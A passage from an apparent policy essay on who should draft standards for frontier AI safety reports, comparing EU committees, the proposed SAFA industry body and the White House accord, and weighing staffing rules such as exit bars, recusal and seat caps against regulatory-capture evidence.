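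The Commission has defended the arrangement with reasoning similar to premise 4 of the staffing argument. Members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission told the Ombudsman that under the same rule, companies that provide AI could not take part in JTC 21, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs. That is a fair objection to banning those companies, but it doesn't apply to publishing who employs each expert, which would not deprive the committee of any expertise. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Even the Commission's officials cannot see the experts' employers on the committee's platform, only the national body that nominated them. Without that information, a researcher could not repeat for JTC 21 what Allen and Ramanna did for the FASB.

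The secrecy also weakens the protection that having many countries take part is supposed to provide. One experienced participant told the Observatory of seeing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In a working group, this can look like agreement among countries, although seven employees do not amount to seven votes, because each country's position is settled by its mirror committee, where the company is one member among dozens. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

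Other protections are stronger. During a public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment on a draft without joining a national body, as ETUC explains. The EU pays four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work of all kinds. The small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all its drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

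The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the Observatory's complaint on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

Most of these protections work by setting one interest against another, so they suit subjects on which companies disagree. Small firms, unions and the Commission all had reasons to resist the international text on "risk", and they could cite the Act in support. The large developers would probably want much the same thing on elicitation, and few of the other members would know enough to argue. Requiring consensus would then help the developers, since a few experts who kept objecting to a demanding clause could hold up the draft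 until somebody softened it.

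## A new foundation or industry-funded body as the standard setter

Standards committees rely on experts whose employers continue to pay them. A new organisation could employ its own drafters, and AI companies spent much of 2026 proposing one. Those companies would also provide most of its funding, so they could end up paying the people who decide what they must disclose.

The designs differ most in who would write the first version of a standard and who could turn it down.

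| Design | Who would write the first text | Who outside the developers could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Its staff, at first in consultation with developers | A federal agency |
| Industry body without oversight | Unsettled, but probably people from the founding companies | Nobody, on current plans |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | Nobody, though an outside auditor may criticise it |
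| Body that takes no industry money | Its staff | Depends on its charter |
| Licensed private verifiers | Each verifier | The office that grants the licences |
| Foundation like the FASB's | A full-time board and its staff | A regulator that recognises the board |

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision.

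The new body would write tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to run the tests related to national security. It would also set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier". At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

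Hassabis mentions frontier safety reports only briefly. He would encourage developers to publish model cards with technical details, as one good practice among several. But whoever writes the tests determines much of what goes into the reports, by deciding what developers measure and how.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download. Hassabis does not promise these members a majority, or say who would choose them, whether they could own shares in a developer, or where the staff would come from. He says most of the funding would probably come from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs.

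Developers would be consulted on the first tests, and this is the weakest point in the design. A new body's staff know least in its first year, when they have to define what counts as a serious attempt at elicitation and decide which models to cover. If people from the developers make those decisions, the body may keep following them in later years. Hassabis wants the tests revised often, perhaps every quarter to begin with, so a bad first choice could be corrected soon. He also wants the body eventually to write "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass.

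Hassabis's reason for held-out tests is technical, but they would also help limit expertise capture. To write them, the body would need staff who had learned elicitation while working there, much as the PCAOB's longest-serving officials learned inspection at the PCAOB. He sets no date for reaching that stage.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that rivals praised the proposal, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from the first day, and Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

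### FINRA's public majority

To guard against influence from its own industry, FINRA requires that governors who represent the public outnumber those who represent brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' July critique of the Hassabis plan mentions this rule and a known weakness it calls "composition drift". The public governors' own conflicts of interest change over time, and the board's attention can move away from the public's priorities even while the number of governors on each side stays the same.

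On a hypothetical board of 21, with 11 public governors and ten from industry, a single public governor who starts consulting for a developer, or hopes to, can give the industry a majority. If eligibility for the public seats depended only on present employment, a developer's recently retired head of policy could hold one from the start.

Even a public majority that stays independent may not control the wording of the standard. FINRA's governors oversee a professional staff who do the detailed work. If an AI board had 11 able public governors, none of whom had run a frontier evaluation, they could vote down an obviously lenient clause. They would have more trouble with a clause requiring "reasonable elicitation effort", because its leniency is harder to see. The governors most likely to notice it would be those from industry.

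The SEC provides a second check on FINRA because it can reject FINRA's rule changes. This works because the SEC employs many people who understand brokers. In AI, the same job might fall to CAISI, which has a small technical staff and has had trouble keeping a director.

The comparison with brokers also makes an industry-funded AI body look better than it would be. FINRA oversees thousands of firms of different sizes, which often disagree about how much a rule should cost them. Industry seats on a frontier AI board would go to a handful of companies that all write the same type of report and would all want to keep its cost low.

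Secrecy adds a staffing difficulty that FINRA never had. A Council on Foreign Relations piece points out that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, whereas a frontier evaluation body would soon produce such findings. Public governors might then need security clearances to see the evidence behind a rule. Requiring clearances would shrink the pool of people who could serve, but governors without them would have to vote on rules after seeing only summaries of the evidence.

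### How the plan lost its government overseer

Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump White House was reviewing a proposal, modeled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun their own talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates these to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

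Other companies objected, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order to set up a public-private body then stalled because it lacked support inside the administration.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The fullest summary of that report, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

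Hardly any of this is on the record. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The details of SAFA's name, tasks, timetable and candidates all come from The Information's unnamed sources. Other outlets mostly repeated that account, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that her publication had not verified it. As of early December, the companies do not seem to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

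If the account is right, SAFA is nobody's first choice. Hassabis had asked for federal oversight, Amodei for a federal agency, and OpenAI, in its June plan, for a stronger CAISI. All three proposals would have given someone outside the companies the power to refuse a weak rule, but SAFA as described gives no outsider that power.

### What SAFA would do, and who might run it

SAFA's reported tasks are close to a standard setter's. It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release, and specify what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for all the testing that frontier models now require, and want SAFA to supplement CAISI's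 testing.

Three developers would decide who is qualified to check their own reports, and this power deserves more attention than it has had. Requiring every lead auditor to have two years' experience of frontier evaluation would largely limit the job to people who had worked at a developer or at one of a few evaluators, even though the rule would sound rigorous. A looser requirement might admit accountancy firms that are good at checking documents but cannot tell when a test has stopped too early.

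The names under discussion are well known:

| Person | Reported post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Chief executive | Venture capitalist at a16z, then White House AI adviser until June 2026 |
| Arati Prabhakar | Chief executive or chair | Head of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Condoleezza Rice | Chief executive or chair | Former secretary of state |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive or chair | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
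| Beth Barnes | Scientific adviser | Founder of METR, formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Scientific adviser | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation and adviser to CAISI, formerly at OpenAI |

李 relays a warning that the working group had not yet approached some of the people on this list and that others might no longer be under consideration. However, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job.

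None of the four candidates for the leading posts is known for testing frontier models. They would bring the political standing that a body without legal powers needs, but they would have to rely on the scientific adviser for expertise in elicitation. Barnes and Christiano are about as well qualified for that role as anyone. But they both worked at OpenAI, and METR began inside a non-profit that Christiano founded, so either would bring much the same training.

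Each also has a conflict. If SAFA required the recusals that Christiano accepted at CAISI, he could give it little advice on testing. If Barnes advised SAFA while still running METR, METR would review developers' reports against standards its chief executive had helped write. Accounting has separate organisations write standards and check reports against them, because a reviewer who wrote a standard is badly placed to notice its errors.

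Nobody has reported who would do the drafting. The working group presumably includes people from the three companies, and someone has to write the first texts before there is a staff. Public employees could do some of this drafting. In October the UK institute offered to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, and observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A British tester could turn that observation into a draft clause on internal models, which would have the same advantage as a NIST zero draft.

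### The Frontier Model Forum's existing texts

The companies already have a shared organisation that writes guidance, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In the launch announcement, which IAPP covered, the founders promised that the Forum would draw on the "technical and operational expertise of its member companies" for evaluations, benchmarks, best practices and standards. The Forum has therefore openly relied on preparers' knowledge from the beginning.

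The Frontier Model Forum's publications include early best practices for safety evaluations (July 2024), a preliminary set of reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations (March 2025) and a technical report on third-party assessments (August 2025). Someone with little time to draft a standard for frontier safety reports would find much of the outline in these documents.

李 describes SAFA as more forceful than the Forum, able to take a direct part in testing and evaluation, while the Forum mainly offers advice. It is unclear whether SAFA would replace the Forum, operate alongside it or take over its documents. Taking over the documents matters most for staffing, because SAFA could hire a wholly independent staff and still start from texts that developers' employees wrote for a different purpose, to share what they were already doing. The new drafters would have to notice what those texts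 left out, which is harder than noticing errors in them.

One person who has worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry. The source is anonymous, but the objection is fair, and SAFA could answer it by publishing a standard that one of its founders visibly did not want.

### The White House accord and six private standards

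Five days after the SAFA report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a different arrangement at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that day in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

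The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

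Under this arrangement, each company writes the standard for its own report. Six companies will produce six sets of minimum standards, and each auditor will presumably check a company against that company's own set. An audit like that can catch a developer that did less testing than it promised, but if the developer promised only two weeks and completed them, the auditor has nothing to report, even if two weeks is inadequate.

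The accord raises few staffing questions because it creates no common body to staff. That may be part of its appeal. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had both spoken against new AI regulation, and 李 reports that their opposition held up the public-private plan, yet both their companies signed the accord. Under it, they have to accept an auditor, but not any rule that a competitor helped write.

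The accord might still be useful to a later standard setter. If the companies published their six standards, a drafter could compare them to see where one required much less than the others. It would be hard to call a clause impracticable if five of the six already accepted it. Finding a clause missing from all six would be more interesting, but would take an outsider with some experience.

### Cohere's "cartel" charge

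In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them," who gets to take part, and whose interests the rules protect.

Cohere competes with the companies it was criticising, so it has its own reason to dislike rules they write, but its criticism doesn't depend on that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require, as Axios points out. Start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder, so the rules would favour the large companies, which is the kind of capture Stigler described.

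Both versions of the plan try to address this concern. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers a voice on the board. SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, unless their models reached the threshold. But SAFA would also set the threshold, which might reasonably alarm a company just below it.

The cartel charge is that rules will be too heavy for small companies, whereas expertise capture would make them too light on large ones. A single standard can have both faults. Suppose it required 40 pages of documented procedures and a dedicated compliance team, but accepted two weeks of elicitation as enough and left out internal models. A start-up would struggle with the paperwork, and readers would still learn little about the largest developer's most capable system. Putting Cohere or an open-source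 group on the board would help with the paperwork, but it would do less about elicitation, since neither has a particular reason to want longer tests.

Critics who distrust an industry body altogether can point to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (August 2026), which proposed that a federal regulator set the standards, using evidence from industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Developers would supply evidence but would not write the standards. Standards could never fall below a level already set, which would protect good rules from later lobbying. This could also make mistaken rules hard to remove, and there will be some, because tests in this field become outdated within months. The regulator would still need staff who could understand what developers submitted.

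### Whether only industry money can hire the drafters

The companies' best reply is that nobody else can afford the staff. Senior AI researchers earn several times what the US government is allowed to pay, and Hassabis lists talent first among his reasons for industry funding.

Hassabis's second reason, computing power, belongs to a different job. Testing every frontier model at scale is expensive. Writing a standard is not, even at generous salaries. Suppose a body employed ten people with frontier evaluation experience at $1 million a year each, and 20 statisticians, lawyers, auditors and security specialists at $300,000:

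10 × $1,000,000 + 20 × $300,000 = $16 million a year

The salaries are invented, but the total is only slightly more than the higher estimate of CAISI's funding for 2026. The $71 million that donors committed to METR over six months would cover that total for more than four years. So the reply is persuasive for a national testing laboratory but weak for a drafting office of 30 people.

Salary is also only part of what a developer offers. Someone who leaves may give up shares worth far more than any foundation could pay. Industry money would not change that unless the new body paid in shares, which would defeat its purpose. Still, the British institute's recruiting shows that some able people will take less money to do this work.

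Industry can also fund a standard setter without choosing its staff. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to pay a fee that supports the FASB. Paying the fee gives companies no say in hiring. They cannot withhold it if they dislike a standard, whereas SAFA's founders could presumably stop paying.

### Paying for the text separately

The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and split the work among three organisations with separate budgets. One would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", another would maintain shared testing equipment, and a third would carry out evaluations. Industry could pay for the equipment, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Under the proposal, "no dollar generated by an AI company" would influence the specifications.

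The split suits the costs, because industry money would fund the expensive part, and the cheap part, where bias does the most harm, would not need it. The paper compares developers who fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

The rule about money is probably too strict if taken literally. It would exclude compulsory fees like those that fund FASB, which seem harmless. It would also raise questions about any donor who became rich from AI shares, and such donors may provide a good part of the philanthropy available for this work.

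Funding from outside the industry doesn't guarantee an independent drafter, and this is the larger difficulty. Someone who left a developer last month could join a body funded entirely by a charity and still write an elicitation rule based on the two weeks that developer usually spends.

Separation could also make the drafters worse at their job. People who write specifications but never run tests will lose touch with current models within a year or so. They would then depend on the evaluators or on developers to tell them what had changed. If drafters were also allowed to use the shared equipment, a drafter who spent one month in four running evaluations on it would stay competent without going back to a developer.

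### Licensed verifiers that write their own rules

In another design, the government would license several private organisations instead of relying on a single standard setter. Each would have its own technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and developers could choose which to join, if any. The organisations would compete on cost and method, under government supervision meant to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

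If five teams each wrote their own standard, one team's blind spot would be less likely to affect every standard, and outsiders could compare the results. A verifier staffed by cybersecurity specialists, for example, might ask for something that former developer staff had never considered.

A developer that can choose its verifier could get a lenient standard from honest drafters by picking whichever one proposes the shortest test. Suppose the right length for a test is six weeks, and five verifiers estimate it independently and without bias. If their estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one week, like those of the insiders in the earlier illustration, the shortest will be about 4.8 weeks on average. With the outsiders' standard deviation of three weeks, it will be about 2.5 weeks.

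Adding verifiers makes this worse because each new verifier, unlike a new member of a panel, gives the developer another chance to find an easy one. With ten verifiers and a spread of one week, the shortest test falls to about 4.5 weeks.

Real developers would not always choose the shortest test. A badge from a lax verifier may be worth little to an insurer or a large customer, and a notorious verifier could lose its licence. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, or set a minimum that every verifier had to meet. But assigning verifiers would remove most of the competition between them, and setting a minimum means setting a standard. Someone in the licensing office would have to know whether 2.5 weeks was too short, and that person would be as hard to find as someone to draft standards for any other body.

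### A foundation with a full-time board

In a foundation modeled on the FASB's, trustees would raise the money and appoint a small full-time board whose only job would be to write standards.

The main difference from FINRA's pattern is that the board works full time. Part-time governors supervise the staff and have to take their word for a good deal, whereas seven full-time members can review a clause on elicitation line by line and send it back. If two or three of them had run frontier evaluations, and had learned the work in different places, they could also disagree with each other in front of colleagues who knew about auditing, statistics or cyberattacks. Of the available designs, this one is closest to the mixed panel that did best in the earlier illustration.

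A new foundation could start small, since it needs no statute to publish a draft on how developers should disclose their elicitation effort, and 30 people are enough to write one. But it would lack authority at first. Companies follow the FASB's standards because the SEC requires it, and no regulator would initially require AI developers to follow the foundation's. New York might, since its new office can consider further reporting requirements, and an office with little frontier AI experience could find it convenient to adopt a text that others had already debated.

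Slowness is a more serious objection. Drafts, comments and votes take time, and a board that worked like the FASB would have difficulty making Hassabis's quarterly revisions. The foundation would probably have to put requirements that change slowly, such as what to disclose, in the standard and leave the current meaning of "state of the art" to guidance that its staff could revise every few months. The staff would then have considerable power, and the board's public votes would no longer show how the staff used it.

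Much would also depend on who chose the first trustees. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose them, the foundation would begin with a chain of appointments like the one Senator Metcalf's staff complained about in 1976. State governments, insurers and security researchers could choose them instead, but those trustees would know few candidates themselves for the seats meant for people who understand elicitation, and would quite likely ask METR for names.

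## Staffing rules and what each could prevent

Premise 4 of the staffing argument is that no staffing rule both removes the tilt toward developers and keeps the knowledge. Developers can influence a drafter through the drafter's remaining financial stake, the hope of a later job, habits learned at a developer, or the board's need for information that only developers hold. Most staffing rules address one of these and do little about the rest, so the premise is nearly right about any single rule. But a board can adopt several rules at once, and it would lose far less talent under some rules than under others.

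### Old employers, shares and recusal

If members must work full time and leave their old employers, as at the FASB, no member votes on a rule while drawing a developer's salary. But members keep the habits they formed in their old jobs, and the board loses people who would serve two days a month but wouldn't give up their careers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the other approach. Its advisory committees consist of outside experts, most of whom keep their jobs, and officials check each member's interests before a meeting. If they find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member or grant a waiver, which the FDA must publish at least 15 days before the meeting. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members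 496 invitations to these meetings. There were 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations for members with ties that might make them look partial.

Recusal excluded about 3% of the members those committees invited. The FDA loses little expertise this way because a member with a stake in one company's drug can sit out that meeting and return for the next. At an AI standard setter, a member in Paul Christiano's position would have to sit out nearly everything, though recusal would still suit the occasional decision about one company, such as a request for an exemption.

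Congress also tried making the FDA stricter, by capping the number of waivers in 2007. Vacancies on the agency's committees reached 24% in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and Congress removed the cap that year. The vacancies may have had other causes. Waivers stayed rare without the cap, never exceeding about 4% of participants in any year from 2015 to 2024, so the FDA evidently finds most of its experts without them. But the cancer drugs committee had 24 waivers in a little over six years, the most in the FDA's drug centre. Most frontier AI experts have worked with industry, so a standard setter in that field may resemble the cancer drugs committee more than the average one.

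Specialists had argued about this before the cap took effect. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, a study for the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) found that more experienced members had needed waivers more often, and concluded that committees without any conflicts might be impossible. *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (FDAnews, 2007) reports that several public interest groups reanalysed the data and replied that the FDA could easily find qualified people without conflicts. The following year, FDA staff and former members told GAO that the agency and industry wanted the same experts. In the early 1990s, an Institute of Medicine committee had worried that the FDA's rules were reducing the agency's expertise without doing much for its integrity.

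FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable* reports that in the 2007 study, the median financial interest of members with waivers was $14,500, and their expertise had no relationship to the total amount. The FDA would therefore have lost little expertise by banning large holdings. In AI, however, the most experienced people often joined a developer early and probably own the most shares, so a duty to sell would be hardest on the candidates a board most wants. Some would refuse, but those who accepted would lose the financial interest and keep their knowledge, so premise 4 is wrong about the part of the tilt that comes from shares.

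### Bars on leaving for a developer

An exit bar stops people from taking certain jobs, or contacting their old colleagues, for a time after they leave. It is meant to weaken the incentive to please a future employer. Some of the best evidence for this incentive comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, report that US examiners grant considerably more patents to the firms that later hire them. Their paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, adds that examiners are also lenient toward firms that merely might hire them, and that the resulting patents are broader and attract fewer later citations. The effect is strongest in years when firms are recruiting examiners. This is a concern for a standard setter whose staff could find work at any of several fast-growing developers.

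Miller and Curry (2026) report that federal prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stayed. This is the opposite of the main finding about the SEC's trial lawyers. Chicago Booth describes research in which equity analysts gave their future employers more favourable forecasts in the year before they moved. The researcher did not claim that this was a deliberate exchange.

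Exit bars reduce the moves they target. Forty US states restrict what former legislators may do, and *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states before and after they adopted such laws. The share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But entry by new candidates also fell, by about 15%, and independents and moderates were the most reluctant to run. The evidence on candidates' quality was mixed, and a study of Italian local politicians that the paper cites found that restrictions raised education levels.

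The explanation may also apply to engineers choosing a job, though their decision is not much like a politician's decision to run. An exit bar is hardest on people who see public service as one stage in a career and easiest on those with a cause. A long bar might therefore leave an AI board with a larger share of people who had made up their minds about AI before they arrived.

The most detailed evidence on unelected officials comes from the payroll records of 22 million federal employees. Those who earn above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found unusually many people earning just below the threshold at 33 agencies. It estimates that 49% of staff at those agencies would accept about $6,400 less a year, or 7.4% of the average salary, to avoid the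 restriction. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) shows that congressional staff also keep their pay below a similar threshold. An AI standard setter should therefore base its restriction on a person's duties, which are harder to adjust than a salary.

The federal bar seems to have changed behaviour at the SEC, which was exempt until 2014. After the exemption ended, SEC attorneys above the threshold brought more enforcement actions. Making the bar longer is another matter. The economists' own summary, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, gives results from a model they fitted to the payroll data:

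| Change in policy | Leniency toward firms | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one-year bar | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

Better detection reduces leniency about three times as much per recruit lost as a longer bar does. The exact figures depend on the model, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. At a standard setter, detection would mean finding weak clauses, so the board could publish its drafts with its reasoning and pay outside evaluators to look for ways around them.

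The evidence above concerns enforcement, votes or permits. Municipal bonds are closer to standard setting, because an official and an investment bank negotiate the text of each bond. Unusual terms make a bond harder to trade, which helps the bank that arranged it and knows who the buyers are. *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2025) found that unusual terms became 6% less common when states restricted officials' later employment. So exit rules can change the text of a document. It is less clear whether the public gains, because unusual terms can also make a government's debt easier to repay. Fisman and colleagues also mention an early study of utility regulators in which such rules had little effect on electricity prices.

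**How fast knowledge goes out of date** matters more in AI than in any of these fields. Suppose half of what an evaluator knows goes out of date every six months, and half of what an auditor knows every ten years. After a year away from frontier models, a quarter of the evaluator's knowledge is still current, and after two years, a sixteenth. After a year away from auditing, 93% of the auditor's knowledge is still current. These half-lives are invented, but an evaluator's knowledge does go out of date much faster than an auditor's.

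A short bar is therefore more effective in AI, because a developer gains little by hiring someone whose secrets are out of date. A two-year bar would nearly end a technical career. People with recent experience and several offers would be the most likely to turn the job down because of it, while someone who had already left the field would lose nothing by accepting.

Barring technical staff from joining a developer for six months after they leave, and board members for a year, seems about right. The standard setter should pay them during that time, and they should be free to work at a university or an independent evaluator, where they could keep up with the field. The bar could also depend on the new job, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends for regulators in general. A drafter might go straight into a developer's basic research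 but not into the team that writes its safety reports. A bar this narrow would be easy to get around, since the researcher could advise that team informally. The federal bar has the same weakness, because former officials may advise behind the scenes.

Some movement between regulators and industry is also useful. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after the firms hired former regulators. According to PBS, a study of more than 35,000 bank regulators found that the best educated left soonest, and argued that the prospect of leaving helps agencies hire better people.

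### Bars on arrival and caps on seats

A cooling-off period on entry instead gives loyalties time to fade and lets the person see how others work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions for people who audit frontier developers. But knowledge goes out of date just as fast during a year's wait before joining as during a year's wait after leaving, and when the wait comes before joining, the board loses that knowledge.

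The evidence also gives less reason to worry about people's past jobs than about the jobs they hope to get next. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) examines the full careers of senior federal regulators and finds that those who had moved between government and the private sector regulated more and enforced more strictly than those who had not. This is compatible with the payroll study, which looked at people protecting their chance to leave. More regulation isn't necessarily better regulation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry experience makes officials timid.

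Scientists who review grant applications are perhaps the closest match to expertise capture, because their bias comes from what they know and like rather than from company payments. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were better at judging projects in their own area but also more biased about them. The benefit slightly outweighed the harm, so replacing them with impartial reviewers might have lowered the quality of the decisions. A larger bias could reverse that result.

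A complete ban on former developer staff would also leave a board with only outsiders' blind spots. The earlier formula for a panel's error can be applied to seven seats, with the same invented figures for insiders and outsiders:

| Board of seven | Error if outsiders err independently | Error if outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No insiders | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Two insiders | 1.3 | 3.1 |
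| Three insiders | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Seven insiders | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Banning insiders does no harm if outsiders err independently, but it does considerable harm if outsiders tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI evaluators, so a cap of two or three insiders is the safer choice. It does fairly well in both cases, although the calculation assumes that insiders' errors are independent of outsiders' errors. A board could also require that no two members come from the same developer.

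Caps also have a weakness, because the label a member is counted under may not show their ties to industry. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives to give a public view. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that some of these representatives are active in groups that drug companies fund, and that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' conflicts. Similarly, a civil society seat on an AI board could go to someone whose organisation depends on grants from a developer.

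### Secondments and pay

Secondees know they will return to their employer, which gives them an incentive to be lenient toward it. Patent examiners were lenient toward firms that only might hire them, so a guaranteed return should worry a board more. Limiting secondments removes much of this incentive, but it doesn't change the habits staff bring from industry, and the board loses its quickest source of knowledge that is only weeks old.

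Borrowing staff from other public bodies would avoid part of this problem. In its plan for a federal AI research centre, the Federation of American Scientists suggests frequent staff exchanges with the centre's government sponsor. A standard setter could arrange the same with the UK institute, whose testers work on unreleased models and would return to the institute rather than to a developer.

Higher pay widens the choice of candidates, but the board cannot outbid a developer that really wants a favour. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) models a firm that offers a regulator a well-paid later job if it gains more from lax rules than the extra wages cost. Suppose a weak clause would save a developer $20 million, and the developer could reward the drafter with an extra $1 million a year for five years. The reward would cost $5 million,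 so the favour would still be worth buying if the board raised the drafter's salary by $500,000.

Pay also does not have to match the industry's. The Federation reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want more freedom in what they study. A board could probably recruit some of these people for well under what a developer pays if it let them publish their methods, but it would have to offer more if it made them sign away the right to publish.

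### Access, dissents and training

A legal right to test models and read internal records addresses dependence on developers' data, which no rule about members' careers can do. Access also keeps staff up to date, which reduces the drawbacks of every other rule. Staff would still need to know how to interpret what they find. And someone who has seen the secrets of five developers is very valuable to each of them, so a board with access has a greater need for an exit bar. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of a team, which would at least limit how many people know those secrets.

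Published dissents make it harder for a majority to soften a clause quietly. A member who lost a vote on elicitation can explain what the rule will miss, and a legislature or a journalist can pursue the issue. The FASB has published dissents for decades. However, members can dissent only about problems they have noticed, and dissents at the FASB became rarer as its members grew more alike.

Publishing a signed dissent against a strict rule may also show a developer whom to reward. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer to reward lenient officials with jobs rather than bribes because everyone can see the reward. In their model, letting officials take industry jobs only after certain decisions is usually more efficient than banning such jobs. A board could similarly waive the exit bar for drafters whose clauses had survived an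 outside search for loopholes, though this would be hard to administer fairly when a clause has several authors.

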